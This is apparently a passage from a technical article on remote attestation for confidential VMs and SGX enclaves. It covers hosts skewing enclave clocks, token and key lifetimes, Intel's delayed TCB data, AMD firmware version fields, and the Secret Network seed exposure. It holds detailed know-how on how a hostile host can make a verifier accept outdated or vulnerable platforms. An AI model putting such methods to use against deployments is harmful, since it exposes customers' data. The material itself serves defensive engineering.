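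Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne could not obtain Triad's code, so they wrote their own version and attacked the step in which an enclave learns how many ticks make a second. The enclave asks the time server to reply either immediately or after one second, and compares the tick counts. The messages are encrypted, but the host can infer the requested wait from their timing. The researchers delayed the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds, so the enclave measured 3,191 million ticks per second instead of 2,900 million. Its clock then lost 91 milliseconds every second, which would put it more than two hours behind after a day.

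Delaying the immediate replies instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds per second. This error also spread, because a Triad enclave prevents time from running backwards by adopting another enclave's time whenever it is later than its own. One compromised host was therefore enough to make enclaves on honest hosts skip ahead. Even without an attack, the clocks drifted by 110 to 210 parts per million, far above NTP's 15.

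*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a successor that addresses these weaknesses. An enclave measures its tick rate over a longer period, for example 100 seconds, and then makes only small corrections. The other enclaves check its clock without changing their own, and at least one of them must be on an honest host. Each enclave also taints its time after 1.5 seconds without an interruption, so a host can no longer avoid the checks by not interrupting it. The paper compares the two protocols with three enclaves each.

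| Test | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, one machine | Drift of hundreds of microseconds per second or more | Within 50 microseconds of the reference |
| No attack, several machines | Off by tens of milliseconds to seconds | Within 1 millisecond |
| One host slows its enclave's clock | Loses 93 milliseconds per second | Within 130 microseconds |
| One host speeds up its enclave's clock | Gains hundreds of milliseconds per second or more | The enclave stops serving time |

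The TriHaRd enclave on the hostile host could supply the time for only 60% of the slowing attack, so its users would probably notice. The experiment ran on a single machine and simulated the attacker's changes to the counter inside the enclave's code.

TriHaRd tolerates hostile hosts only if they are a minority. In the running example, one company operates the whole data centre, so renting three servers there would not produce an honest majority. The customer would need servers from different operators. However, an enclave discards a check if it is interrupted while waiting for the reply, and longer distances between servers make that more likely. For a confidential VM, a protected counter and an authenticated time server are simpler.

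### A verifier that runs on the host's time

Verifiers often run in TEEs so that their users don't have to trust the cloud provider. Suppose the company moves its verifier into a second confidential VM in the same data centre, and that VM takes its date from the host. As before, the verifier's vendor data dates from day 20, but this time it expires on day 35. On day 40 the host sets the verifier's clock back to day 24 and blocks the download of newer data. The old data then appears unexpired, so the verifier accepts the platform despite the firmware flaw announced on day 25.

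The same false date lets the verifier accept a certificate that expired on day 30, or a token captured on day 24 that was valid for a few hours. *TriHaRd*, by Bettinger and colleagues, lists evading credential expiry among the effects of clock manipulation.

A nonce lets the verifier reject reports created before the nonce was issued, but a host that can slow the verifier's clock can deliver a report hours late without appearing to exceed the age limit. A protected counter lets the verifier enforce the age limit, but the verifier still needs an outside source for the date.

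The verifier can withhold all results until it receives an authenticated time within its round-trip limit. The host can then stop verification by blocking the time server, but it could also do that by switching the verifier off. Alternatively, the company can run the verifier on its own machine, where the data centre's host has no influence over the clock.

A correct time reading can become stale before the verifier acts on it. For example, the verifier may confirm at 11:59 that a token is valid until noon, and the host may then pause the verifier until three o'clock. When the verifier resumes, it continues with the next instruction and accepts the expired token. Under TriHaRd, an SGX enclave can detect such an interruption and restart the check. A confidential VM can shorten the gap by reading its protected counter again just before sending its answer, but the host can still pause the VM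 after that reading or delay the answer on the network.

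## How long a verifier's answer and a released secret stay in use

A verifier usually issues its attestation result as a signed token with an expiry time. The relying party can act on the token immediately, store it for later requests, or issue its own credential in exchange. In the running example, the company's key server receives the token on day 0 and gives the VM the key that decrypts the model weights. The token expires within hours, but the VM keeps the key for 40 days.

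### From token to key

Suppose the VM also has to read customers' files from cloud storage. The storage service accepts only credentials from the cloud's identity service, not attestation tokens. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes a default token that a workload can present to Google's identity service to get such a credential. Alibaba Cloud's customers can register its attestation service as an identity provider with Alibaba's or Amazon's access management, according to Alibaba Cloud's *How remote attestation works*. The identity service checks the token once and issues a credential. After that, the storage service checks only the credential.

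| Item | When it expires |
|---|---|
| Evidence | When it exceeds the verifier's age limit |
| Attestation token | At the expiry time written in it |
| Verdict stored by the relying party | Only if the relying party sets a limit |
| Session or cloud credential | At its own expiry time, which may be later than the token's |
| Released key | Never |
| Decrypted weights | Never |

A verifier generally cannot withdraw a token, because the relying party checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the verifier. Ordinary sign-in tokens can have the same weakness. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps their lifetime at one hour. If the ministry allowed eight hours and someone stole a token, it could not revoke the user's session until the eight hours were up.

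A stolen attestation token is less useful if the secret is encrypted so that only the VM's private key can decrypt it. According to Microsoft, Azure's verifier checks the VM's public key against the hash in the hardware report and copies the key into the token. The key server can then encrypt the secret with that public key. This doesn't stop the attacker from day 9, who controls the VM and so has both the token and the private key.

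### When the relying party may act on a result

Birkholz and colleagues give two tests for a relying party whose clock roughly agrees with the verifier's:

time of operation < expiry time in the result

time of operation − time of result < threshold

The verifier chooses the expiry time, and the relying party chooses the threshold. Suppose the verifier issues an eight-hour token at 09:00 and the key server's threshold is ten minutes. The key server will release the key at 09:08 but refuse at 09:15, although the token is valid until 17:00.

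Both tests use the time of the operation, so the relying party has to repeat them for each operation. If the VM opens a connection at 16:55 and requests another key over it at 17:30, the token has expired in the meantime. Birkholz and colleagues allow a relying party to use a result for the lifetime of a connection, but only while it still considers the result fresh enough.

If the clocks are not synchronised, the result can state a lifetime instead of an expiry time. The relying party then counts from the moment it sent its own nonce:

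time of operation − time of sending the nonce < stated lifetime

In the passport model, this test alone can allow almost twice the intended lifetime. Suppose the VM holds an eight-hour result for 7 hours and 59 minutes before it answers the key server's nonce. The key server starts counting at the nonce, so it would accept the result for another eight hours. The relying party can prevent this by also counting the interval that the VM reports:

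(time of operation − time of sending the nonce) + (time of presenting the result − time of evidence) < threshold

With an eight-hour threshold, the result remains usable for less than another minute. A relying party with a synchronised clock can check the expiry time instead, so it does not have to trust the VM's arithmetic.

Sessions can complicate these tests, as in Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker that stores a client's token in a session with its own timeout. In *Revisit auth session timeout*, the developer mythi (2024) pointed out that an administrator could combine a long session with a short-lived token, and that the interface for fetching secrets would then ignore the token's expiry. Another developer replied that the timeout only determines how long the broker stores the token, and that a client whose token has expired must attest again. A third said that newer code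 verifies the stored token again when it reads the claims, but that one of the token verifiers did not seem to check whether the token was still valid.

### Lifetimes in current services

Azure's tokens last eight hours, and Microsoft offers no way to change this. The sample token for an SEV-SNP machine in Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* also expires 28,800 seconds (eight hours) after issue.

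Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's program in a confidential VM with a hardened operating system. A launcher inside the VM fetches a new default token every hour. Google Cloud does not state how long the token lasts, but it would need to last at least an hour to avoid gaps. A relying party that wants a more recent token can ask the workload for one with up to six nonces.

The sample Intel Trust Authority token in Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) expires 300 seconds after issue, although Intel does not call this the default. Trust Authority is easy to confuse with an older Intel service for SGX enclaves, which Intel discontinued on 2 April 2025, recommending Trust Authority as one of the replacements. In June 2025, Intel (2025) made Trust Authority free for customers using TEEs on Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud. Intel was still updating the service's documentation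 in June 2026.

The same sample token from Intel includes results for NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), which NVIDIA's own service verifies. These results have no expiry time of their own, so a relying party can judge how long to accept them only by the outer token's five-minute lifetime. The overall claims listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include a nonce but no expiry time.

For Trustee, the administrator sets the token's lifetime, and Red Hat, which distributes its own build, uses five minutes in a sample configuration.

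| Service | Token lifetime | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | 8 hours, fixed | New attestation request |
| Google Confidential Space | No stated value | Every hour for the default token; on request for others |
| Intel Trust Authority | 5 minutes in a sample; no stated default | New attestation request |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | No stated value | No stated rule |
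| Trustee | Configurable; 5 minutes in Red Hat's sample | New attestation once the token expires |

Some software limits how long the attestation report is valid, instead of limiting a token. Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform for computing in TEEs, sets this limit to 3,600 seconds (one hour) in the constant `teaclave_config::build::ATTESTATION_VALIDITY_SECS`.

A VM that failed verification can still have an unexpired token. By default, Intel Trust Authority issues a token even if the evidence fails the customer's policies, and lists the matched and unmatched policies in the token. Intel says that since April 2024 customers have been able to request that it issue a token only if every policy matches. The platform in Intel's sample token has the status "OutOfDate", even though the token's signature and expiry time are valid. A relying party that records only that a VM has a valid token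 loses the policy results and the platform's status.

### The age of the facts at the moment of use

The lifetimes of the token and the session add up. Let E be the greatest age of evidence that the verifier accepts, L the token's lifetime, and S the length of a session that the VM opens with the token. In the worst case, each step happens at the last permitted moment. The verifier issues the token when the evidence has reached age E, the VM opens the session just before the token expires, and the VM uses the session until it ends. Facts that were current when the processor signed the evidence then have the age:

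E + L + S

The following table assumes that the verifier accepts evidence up to five minutes old and that sessions last one hour, as the Ministry of Justice's sign-in tokens do.

| | Azure's token | Intel's sample token |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (E) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Token (L) | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Session (S) | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Worst-case age | 9 hours 5 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
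| Worst-case age if the session ends with the token | 8 hours 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

With Intel's short token, most of the delay comes from the session, so a company that shortens its tokens to five minutes but leaves its sessions at an hour gains less than it might expect. If the VM can extend a session without attesting again, S has no upper limit.

The formula applies only to facts that were current when the processor signed the evidence. A launch measurement is older, so the time since launch has to be added. For the verdict on the platform's firmware, the age of the verifier's vendor data also matters. For example, Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* lets a verifier reuse AMD's revocation list for 24 hours by default.

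Suppose the vendor announces the firmware flaw at noon on day 25, and the verifier immediately starts rejecting the platform. An Azure token issued at 11:59 remains valid until 19:59. A session that the VM opens at 19:58 lasts until 20:58, almost nine hours after the announcement. The company can end access sooner if the cloud lets it cancel the session or block the VM's identity, but this is a separate step from changing the verifier's policy.

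### Why systems store results

Shorter token lifetimes mean more checks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 VMs, and each renews its token when the old one expires. The verifier handles 3,000 requests a day if tokens last eight hours, and 288,000 if they last five minutes.

Each check also takes time, because the VM has to obtain a nonce, request a report from the processor and wait for the verifier. On an AMD server, all the VMs share one Secure Processor, and Google Cloud warns that a host can throttle a VM's access to it. Attesting for every customer request would slow a model server's answers and let the host delay them further.

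Stored tokens also help VMs keep working during a verifier outage. If each VM renews its token halfway through the lifetime, an eight-hour token has at least four hours left when an outage begins, while a five-minute token may have only two and a half minutes. Operators of a shared verifier also need some control over its load. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services, until then open to anyone, would require API keys from 15 August 2025, to improve reliability and security. API keys let an operator identify customers and limit their requests.

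Storing results makes changes take effect late. If the company tightens its policy at noon, tokens issued under the old policy still work until they expire. A stored refusal can also last too long. If the host repairs its firmware on day 26, a key server that has stored the previous day's verdict will keep refusing the VM until it queries the verifier again.

Verifiers also store data. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists a February 2025 fix for "regular cache invalidation", the routine removal of stored data that is no longer valid, but does not specify which data. A relying party that receives a new token may therefore not know how old the information behind it is.

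### Why nobody can recall a released key

In Intel's demonstration of key release with an encrypted AI model, a key broker releases the decryption key only after Trust Authority has attested the workload. Similarly, Trustee by default denies requests from clients that have not presented valid evidence, according to NVIDIA. These rules apply when a VM requests a key and do not affect keys it already has.

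Suppose on day 25 the company tells its key server to refuse platforms with the outdated firmware. The running VM doesn't need to ask for the key again, so it keeps serving customers until day 40. The new rule takes effect only if the VM restarts and asks for the key, or if another VM on the same platform asks for it.

A VM may not contact the key server again even when it restarts. Software in a TEE can seal a secret, which means encrypting it under a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and, typically, from the software's measurement. The same software on the same chip can then recover the secret from disk without contacting anyone. Sealing lets a service restart during a key server outage, but it removes the check at restart. This is a problem for systems such as the Secret Network blockchain, whose nodes each keep a sealed copy of the same key.

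The company can instruct the VM to delete the key, but no field in the hardware report shows whether the VM did so. Switching off the VM removes the copy in its memory, but leaves sealed copies on disk and anything an attacker has sent elsewhere. The attacker from day 9 no longer needs the key, because she already has the decrypted weights.

Software can delete a key when it loses contact with the key manager. Thales' *Configure the Time Out Failure* describes an agent that protects Windows directory servers, which are not TEEs. The agent gives the server access to its protected data at startup and starts a timer, set to 30 seconds by default. If the agent cannot reach the key manager in time, it shuts the system down or, in a recovery mode, removes the keys from memory. This helps if someone steals the machine and starts it elsewhere. But an attacker who controls the operating system could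 disable the agent or copy the keys before the timer runs out.

### Limiting what a released key can open

The company could keep the key in an outside service that performs each operation for the VM. The VM sends encrypted data and receives the decrypted version, or sends a hash and receives a signature. Or the company could release keys to the VM but replace them regularly (key rotation). In the following table, the key protects the customers' files, the company changes it every seven days, and the key server refuses the VM from day 25.

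| | One-time release | Outside key service | Weekly rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the VM's memory | Until shutdown | Never | Until the VM deletes it after a change |
| What the attacker of day 9 can read | All files under the key | Files she has the service decrypt | Files under the current key, and under later keys she obtains |
| Effect of the refusal on day 25 | None until a restart | The next operation fails | The VM does not receive the key of day 28 |
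| Cost in speed | None after launch | A network round trip for each operation | Re-encryption at each change |
| Effect of a key-server outage | Blocks launches and restarts | Stops every operation that needs the key | Delays the next change and blocks restarts |

An outside key service suits signing keys best, because the VM needs only the signatures. An attacker can still read any customer files she gets the service to decrypt, but the service can limit the rate of requests and record which files she opened. The service gives the model weights little protection, because the VM needs all of them in decrypted form to answer customers, and the attacker can copy them from memory without seeing the key.

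The added delay depends on how often the VM uses the key. If each call to the service takes 10 milliseconds and answering one customer requires decrypting 50 files one after another, the calls add half a second to the answer. The VM also could not open new files while the service was down, which at 99.9% availability would be about 58 minutes over the 40 days. To reduce both problems, the service could release a separate key for each file and let the VM store these keys for a few minutes, but an attacker could then copy them.

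With weekly rotation, the company replaces the key on days 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. The attacker takes the current key on day 9. On day 14, the VM requests the next key, and the key server releases it because the launch measurement still matches, so the attacker gets that key too. Rotation therefore does not remove an attacker who remains in the VM. It does help if she loses access, for example because the VM restarts on day 12, since the key she copied will not open files that the company encrypts from day 14 onwards. Rotation also gives the company a regular chance to refuse an outdated platform, as on day 28, three days after the vendor announces the flaw. Some systems do the same with short-lived credentials and require a new attestation for each renewal.

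Rotation takes little work if the company uses the new key only for new files, but the old key still opens the old ones. To retire the old key, the company has to re-encrypt everything under it. At one gigabyte per second, a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, during which the VM needs both keys. Re-encryption cannot protect files that the attacker has already copied along with the old key. The weights do not change from week to week, so a stolen copy keeps its value until the company replaces the model.

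## How a verifier learns that a platform is out of date

A verifier checks the version numbers in an attestation report against the vendor's collateral, because the numbers alone don't show whether those versions are still safe. The collateral has its own dates, separate from the report's, so the same report can pass one verifier and fail another on the same day if their collateral has different dates.

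The previous section assumed that the company's verifier starts rejecting the platform as soon as the vendor announces the flaw on day 25. With Intel's default data, the verifier would start rejecting it about 12 months later.

### Version numbers and Intel's TCB Info

Intel assigns a security version number (SVN) to each platform component it can update. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, says that Intel may raise a component's SVN when an update fixes a security problem. The processor then refuses to load microcode with a lower number.

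The verifier compares these numbers with TCB Info, a file that Intel signs for each type of processor. The file lists several TCB levels, from newest to oldest, and each level has a set of minimum SVNs, a date and a status. For a TDX machine, Intel prescribes the following comparison:

1. The verifier reads the processor type from the certificate that accompanies the quote, and selects the matching TCB Info.
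2. Starting with the newest level, it compares 17 SVNs from the certificate and up to 16 from the TDX report with the level's minimums. If even one is too low, it moves down to the next level.
3. The first level that the platform meets in full determines the status. If the platform meets none, Intel doesn't support it.
4. For newer TDX modules, the verifier also looks up the module's own SVN in a separate list.

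Intel's sample file has two levels that differ in only one SVN. The newer level requires that SVN to be at least 11 and has the status "UpToDate", and the older one requires at least 5 and has the status "OutOfDate". A platform where that SVN is 10 is therefore out of date, however new its other components are.

The sample file was issued on 13 April 2022 and has a next-update date of 13 May 2022, but its newest TCB level dates from November 2021. A recent issue date therefore shows only that Intel signed the file recently. To find out which security fixes the file takes into account, the verifier needs the evaluation data number. Intel raises this number with each TCB recovery, its process for making a set of fixes visible in attestation.

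The status can have seven values.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform meets the newest level in the data |
| SWHardeningNeeded | As above, but the attested software may need protective changes |
| ConfigurationNeeded | As above, but the host may need to change a setting |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a fix that the data requires |
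| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | As above, and the host may need to change a setting |
| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy |

Some statuses other than "UpToDate" remain even on a fully patched machine. Intel's SGX guidance lists flaws for which a platform with hyper-threading switched on gets "ConfigurationNeeded". Other flaws need changes in the enclave's software, and Intel's data cannot show whether the developer has made them. A verifier that accepts only "UpToDate" would reject such platforms permanently, so its operator has to decide which other statuses to accept.

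### Early and standard data

A verifier that downloads TCB Info from Intel can set a parameter called "update". With the value "early", it normally gets the new data on the day Intel discloses the flaws. With "standard", it gets the same data 12 months later. The default is "standard".

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the dates for recent recoveries, and an older edition from Intel has those for recovery 18.

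| Recovery | Disclosure and "early" data | "Standard" data |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

"UpToDate" therefore depends on the setting. Intel's definition counts only fixes that attestation currently enforces, and enforcement begins a year later under "standard". Intel also states that processors it no longer services get no positive status, starting with the first recovery after servicing ends, but it limits this statement to verifiers that use "early" or the newest evaluation data number.

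A verifier can also request the data for a specific recovery between those returned by the two settings. On 1 September 2025, "early" returned recovery 20 and "standard" still returned recovery 17. A company whose host had installed the fixes up to recovery 19 could request the data for 19. The host would have failed under "early", while "standard" would have passed it even without the fixes from recoveries 18 and 19.

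### Recovery 21 in December 2026

Recovery 21 fixes flaws in the TDX module, including one in live migration. Google and Intel reviewed that feature together in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers, the fixes are in module version 1.5.24. As of June 2026, Intel's schedule still listed 10 February 2027 for the default data and no later recovery.

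On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in the TDX module, which affect module versions up to 1.5.28 on these servers. The most severe may let an attacker with privileged access to the host's system software gain further privileges and obtain confidential data. The fixed version from recovery 21 is therefore also vulnerable. It is unclear whether Intel has started a recovery 22 for these flaws.

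The following table shows the resulting statuses on 5 December 2026 for a fifth-generation Xeon server whose other components are current. It assumes that Intel has kept to its schedule and that recovery 21 is still the newest.

| TDX module version | "Standard" (recovery 20) | "Early" (recovery 21) | Fixes still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5.16 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate | Recoveries 20 and 21, August 2026 |
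| 1.5.16 to 1.5.23 | UpToDate | OutOfDate | Recovery 21, August 2026 |
| 1.5.24 to 1.5.28 | UpToDate | UpToDate | August 2026 |
| Above 1.5.28 | UpToDate | UpToDate | None of these |

A default verifier reports "UpToDate" for a module whose flaws have been public for almost ten months. Intel Trust Authority would report the same module as "OutOfDate", because it applies each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. If Intel has published a recovery 22 for the August flaws, a verifier using "early" data would reject the third row too.

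### Telling valid versions of the data apart

Because "early" and "standard" data are both valid, a verifier can receive the older version without asking for it. This matters when the verifier gets its data through the cloud operator, whose platform it is supposed to judge. *Act now* (Beekman, May 2025), written for Fortanix, a seller of confidential computing products, explained that a verifier relying only on Intel's signatures could not tell whether it had the newest version. TCB Info already contained an evaluation data number, but the verifier had no signed statement of the highest existing number.

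Beekman thinks this was a minor problem as long as the valid versions were at most six weeks apart. For the March 2024 recovery, Intel kept the old data valid for six months after disclosure, and for the November 2024 recovery it extended this to 12 months. A host could then put off security updates for a year without the workload's owner noticing. Fortanix says it raised the issue with Intel in September 2024.

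In April 2025, Intel began to publish a signed list of evaluation data numbers, with the date of each recovery. A verifier can use the list to set its own deadline:

required number = highest number whose recovery date is at least G days ago

G is the grace period, the time the company gives the host to install the fixes. With a grace period of 90 days, the company would accept data from recovery 20 through 10 May 2026, then require recovery 21, nine months before Intel's default does. The verifier then rejects TCB Info with a lower number, even if Intel's signature on it is valid.

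The list can itself be out of date. It includes a date by which Intel suggests downloading it again, 30 days after issue in Intel's sample, but Intel can add a recovery before then. If the host delivers the list, it can keep supplying an old copy until that date, so the verifier should download the list directly from Intel. The verifier also needs a clock that the host can't set back.

### The case for a long window

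Intel argues for a grace period because installing fixes takes time. A cloud operator has to patch its whole fleet, and the owner of a workload may also have to change software. Intel warns in its SGX guidance that a relying party could lock out a large share of its users if every unpatched machine became "OutOfDate" on the day of disclosure. Intel also found that no single grace period suited everyone. Under an older SGX attestation system, some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none.

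New data can also contain mistakes. In May 2025, Intel's "early" data for recovery 19 required some platforms to get a firmware update through the BIOS when a microcode update from the operating system should have been enough. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, by Scott_R_Intel, acknowledged the error. Verifiers using the "standard" data avoided it.

Beekman objects that 12 months is far longer than normal patching deadlines. Intel's reasons support a grace period, but they don't explain why it should last 12 months when the default in 2023 was six to eight weeks. Attackers can study a flaw from the day it is disclosed, and a TEE is supposed to protect the workload from the same operator who benefits from the delay.

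Much of the disagreement is about the default, because a company that doesn't know about the setting sees "UpToDate" and has no reason to look further. Companies that know about it can choose "early" and then make exceptions, as Intel recommends to Trust Authority's customers.

One of Intel's sample policies accepts an outdated platform for seven months, counted from the date of the platform's TCB level rather than from the disclosure of the flaw. A platform whose level dates from 12 August 2025 is accepted until 12 March 2026, only 30 days after the disclosure of recovery 21. If the recovery had been disclosed in April 2026 instead, the platform would have had no grace period.

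Another sample policy rejects platforms to which particular security advisories apply. It works only if the list of advisories is complete, but Intel's verification library sometimes left out those for the TDX module. Intel fixed the error in version 1.24, released in late 2025. This is probably the same defect that Intel (2026) later described in an advisory about security information omitted in versions 1.14 to 1.23. The library still returned the correct status, so a policy that also checked it was less exposed.

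### Cached data

Many verifiers use a local cache instead of contacting Intel for each check. Intel's data commonly expires after 30 days, so a cache can extend the 12-month delay by up to a month. A default verifier that refreshes its cache on 9 February 2027, the day before recovery 21 reaches the default data, could use the old data until 11 March and so accept the vulnerable TDX module for 13 months after disclosure.

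Operators can use this delay to create a grace period for patching. Intel describes refreshing the cache the day before new data appears, then leaving it alone while patching the machines. Every workload that relies on the cache gets the same grace period. Intel's library can also accept expired data. It returns a warning, but if the calling program ignores it, the expiry date doesn't limit how old the data can be.

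Old revocation lists cause similar trouble. In 2025, researchers demonstrating an attack called TEE.fail built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists in response. But the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained a cached list from before the update, and Intel warned that the tool would still accept the fake attestations.

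### AMD's four platform versions

For AMD processors, the company takes the minimum versions in its policy from AMD's security bulletins. The SEV-SNP report contains four platform version fields, each with a different meaning in AMD's firmware specification.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CURRENT_TCB | The version running when the Secure Processor creates the report |
| COMMITTED_TCB | The version below which the host can no longer go |
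| REPORTED_TCB | The version from which the chip derives the key that signs the report |
| LAUNCH_TCB | The current version at the VM's launch or import |

The reported version can be lower than the current one. Each version has its own signing key and certificate, so a host updating thousands of machines can keep reporting the old version until the new certificates are in place. The chip's key derivation is designed to prevent old firmware from obtaining a newer version's key. The signature is therefore stronger evidence for the reported version than for the current one, which is only a number the firmware writes into the report.

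Suppose the host installs new SEV-SNP firmware while the VM is running, and its SVN rises from 24 to 25.

| Moment | Current | Committed | Reported | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, launch | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Day 26, installation | 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Day 27, commit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 |

On day 26, a policy that checks only the current version accepts the platform, even though the host can still return to version 24 after the check. From day 27, the host can no longer go back. A policy that requires a committed version of at least 25 rejects any platform that can still return to version 24.

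The verifier must also compare each component separately. On third- and fourth-generation EPYC server chips, the microcode version occupies the highest byte of the 64-bit value. If a program compares the whole value as a single number, newer microcode can hide outdated SEV-SNP firmware.

In February 2025, AMD published the minimum versions that fix a flaw that let a host administrator load malicious microcode. The SEV-SNP firmware needs a security version number (SVN) of at least 24 on third-generation EPYC chips and 23 on fourth-generation chips. The host has to update its BIOS and reboot, which ends every VM on the machine, before the attestation report can show the fix.

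Some fixes don't raise every version number a verifier might check. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that lets someone with physical access run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD considers such attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model but provided a mitigation anyway. The package for third-generation chips left the boot loader's SVN unchanged, so a verifier can't tell whether the mitigation is installed by requiring a minimum value for that SVN. AMD instead lists bit 5 of the report's platform information as the indicator. According to AMD's firmware specification, this bit shows that the firmware has checked the memory for aliases (different addresses that lead to the same data) since the last reset. Asad and colleagues trace this check to BadRAM, an attack that used such aliases.

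AMD released the mitigation for third-generation chips in December 2025 but published the bulletin only in August 2026. A company that changes its policy only after a bulletin would therefore not have required the bit during those eight months.

### Updates under a running VM

Whether a long-running VM can benefit from a fix depends on what the host has to restart. Intel divides fixes for TDX platforms into several types.

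| Updated component | What the host has to do before attestation shows the fix |
|---|---|
| TDX module | Replace it while VMs run, if the hypervisor supports this; otherwise restart the machine |
| Microcode that the operating system can load | The same |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | Install a new BIOS |
| Authenticated code module in the BIOS | Install a new BIOS and restart from a full power-off |

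Recovery 21 needs only a new TDX module, so a host with the right hypervisor can install it without stopping the company's VM. But if the company relies on the report from day 0, it will consider the platform outdated even after the update. A new report may not fix this, because Intel's comparison procedure uses the launch value, TEE_TCB_SVN. A verifier that ignores TEE_TCB_SVN_2 would keep rejecting the patched platform until the VM restarted.

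An old report can also make the platform look more up to date than it is. Suppose an AMD host launches the VM on day 0 with firmware 25 installed but only 24 committed, then goes back to 24 on day 10. The report from day 0 still shows 25. A new report on day 15 would show 24 as the current version. But if the host reinstalled 25 on day 20, a report from day 40 would show 25 as both the launch and current version, and the verifier could not tell from it that the platform had run 24 for ten days.

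If the committed version had already been 25 on day 0, the host could not have gone lower while the VM remained on that machine. The company can therefore refuse to release the key until the host has committed the version it wants, so that the check at launch also protects against later downgrades.

Version checks do not cover the time before an update. If the firmware version at launch has a known flaw and the current version does not, the VM ran on vulnerable firmware for some time, and the attestation report does not show how long. A host that used the flaw to copy the model weights on day 5 can install the fix on day 26 and pass every version check from then on.

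## Deployments that accepted outdated platforms

An outdated platform can pass verification because the vendor's data does not yet mark it as outdated, because the software that receives the verdict ignores it, or because the service's operator chooses to accept outdated platforms. There are public examples of each. The two best documented are the blockchain Secret Network and the video player PowerDVD, which both date from 2022 and involve Intel's SGX enclaves. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the SGX.Fail website for a study by ten security researchers, describes both cases.

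### Secret Network

Secret Network runs programs on a public blockchain while keeping their inputs and stored data encrypted. Each node that processes transactions has an SGX enclave, and every enclave holds the same secret, called the consensus seed. Users encrypt their messages with a public key derived from the seed, and the enclaves decrypt them. Anyone who obtains the seed can read every private transaction since the chain began, although users' funds generally stay safe.

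A new node received the seed once it passed attestation. Intel ran the verifier, the Intel Attestation Service, so Intel set the schedule for when an unpatched processor would stop passing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers of a processor flaw report it privately to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network |
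| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network's developers freeze the registration of new nodes |
| 2 November 2022 | An upgrade ejects vulnerable nodes, and registration reopens for processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery lets attestation tell patched machines from unpatched ones |

Intel originally planned the recovery for 7 March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public. Until the recovery, an unpatched machine could still pass attestation, so Secret Network could not detect that it was outdated. The network's documentation listed server hardware as a requirement for nodes, which led the community to believe that the flaw did not affect them. In fact, the network also accepted ordinary PCs, and Genkin and Garman point out in *SGX.Fail*, their talk about the study, that Intel's server chips share their architecture with its PC chips.

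The researchers bought an inexpensive PC with the flaw and registered it for less than a dollar by following the public instructions. The PC passed attestation, received the seed and stored a sealed copy on its disk. The flaw let software outside an enclave read data that the processor had left behind while working for the enclave. The researchers used it to recover the seed as the enclave unsealed it. To prove they had the main network's seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it. They say they then disposed of the key material.

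Anyone who registered a vulnerable machine in the eight weeks between disclosure and the freeze could recover the seed months or years later, because recovering it from the sealed copy requires no contact with the network. Patching other machines would not help. A new seed would protect only data encrypted after the change, and in 2022 the network had no way to change its seed.

The developers froze registration by revoking their own access key to Intel's service. For four weeks, no new node could obtain a signed verdict, even if its machine did not have the flaw. According to Secret Network (2022), the November upgrade ejected only the vulnerable nodes, deleted their secrets, and required them to patch before returning. However, an owner who had copied the disk before the deletion would still have had the sealed seed.

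The number of people who could have used this opportunity is disputed. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. They counted about 20 such machines that had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and traced nearly all of the others to known participants. They were confident that no data had leaked. But their count relies on registration transactions, and SGX.Fail describes a way to prepare the attack without creating one. Secret Network considered this possible in theory but not plausible. The registration records are good evidence about nodes that joined openly, but they cannot rule out a hidden copy, so SGX.Fail's advice to treat past transactions as possibly exposed seems safer.

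In 2025, researchers published WireTap and Battering Ram, two physical attacks on SGX machines. Secret Network suspended new nodes, limited the network to an allowlist of known ones and changed its seed, which it was able to do by then. Checking for outdated platforms would not have stopped these attacks, because they let an attacker forge attestations. Intel considers them outside SGX's protection, so there was no patched version to require.

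### PowerDVD and the wait for BIOS updates

CyberLink's PowerDVD plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It receives the disc keys inside an SGX enclave, which is supposed to keep them from the PC's owner. Intel's service reported unpatched machines with the status "GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE", but PowerDVD accepted them. According to the researchers, it did so because few PCs could play these discs and requiring a BIOS update would have excluded many of those PCs.

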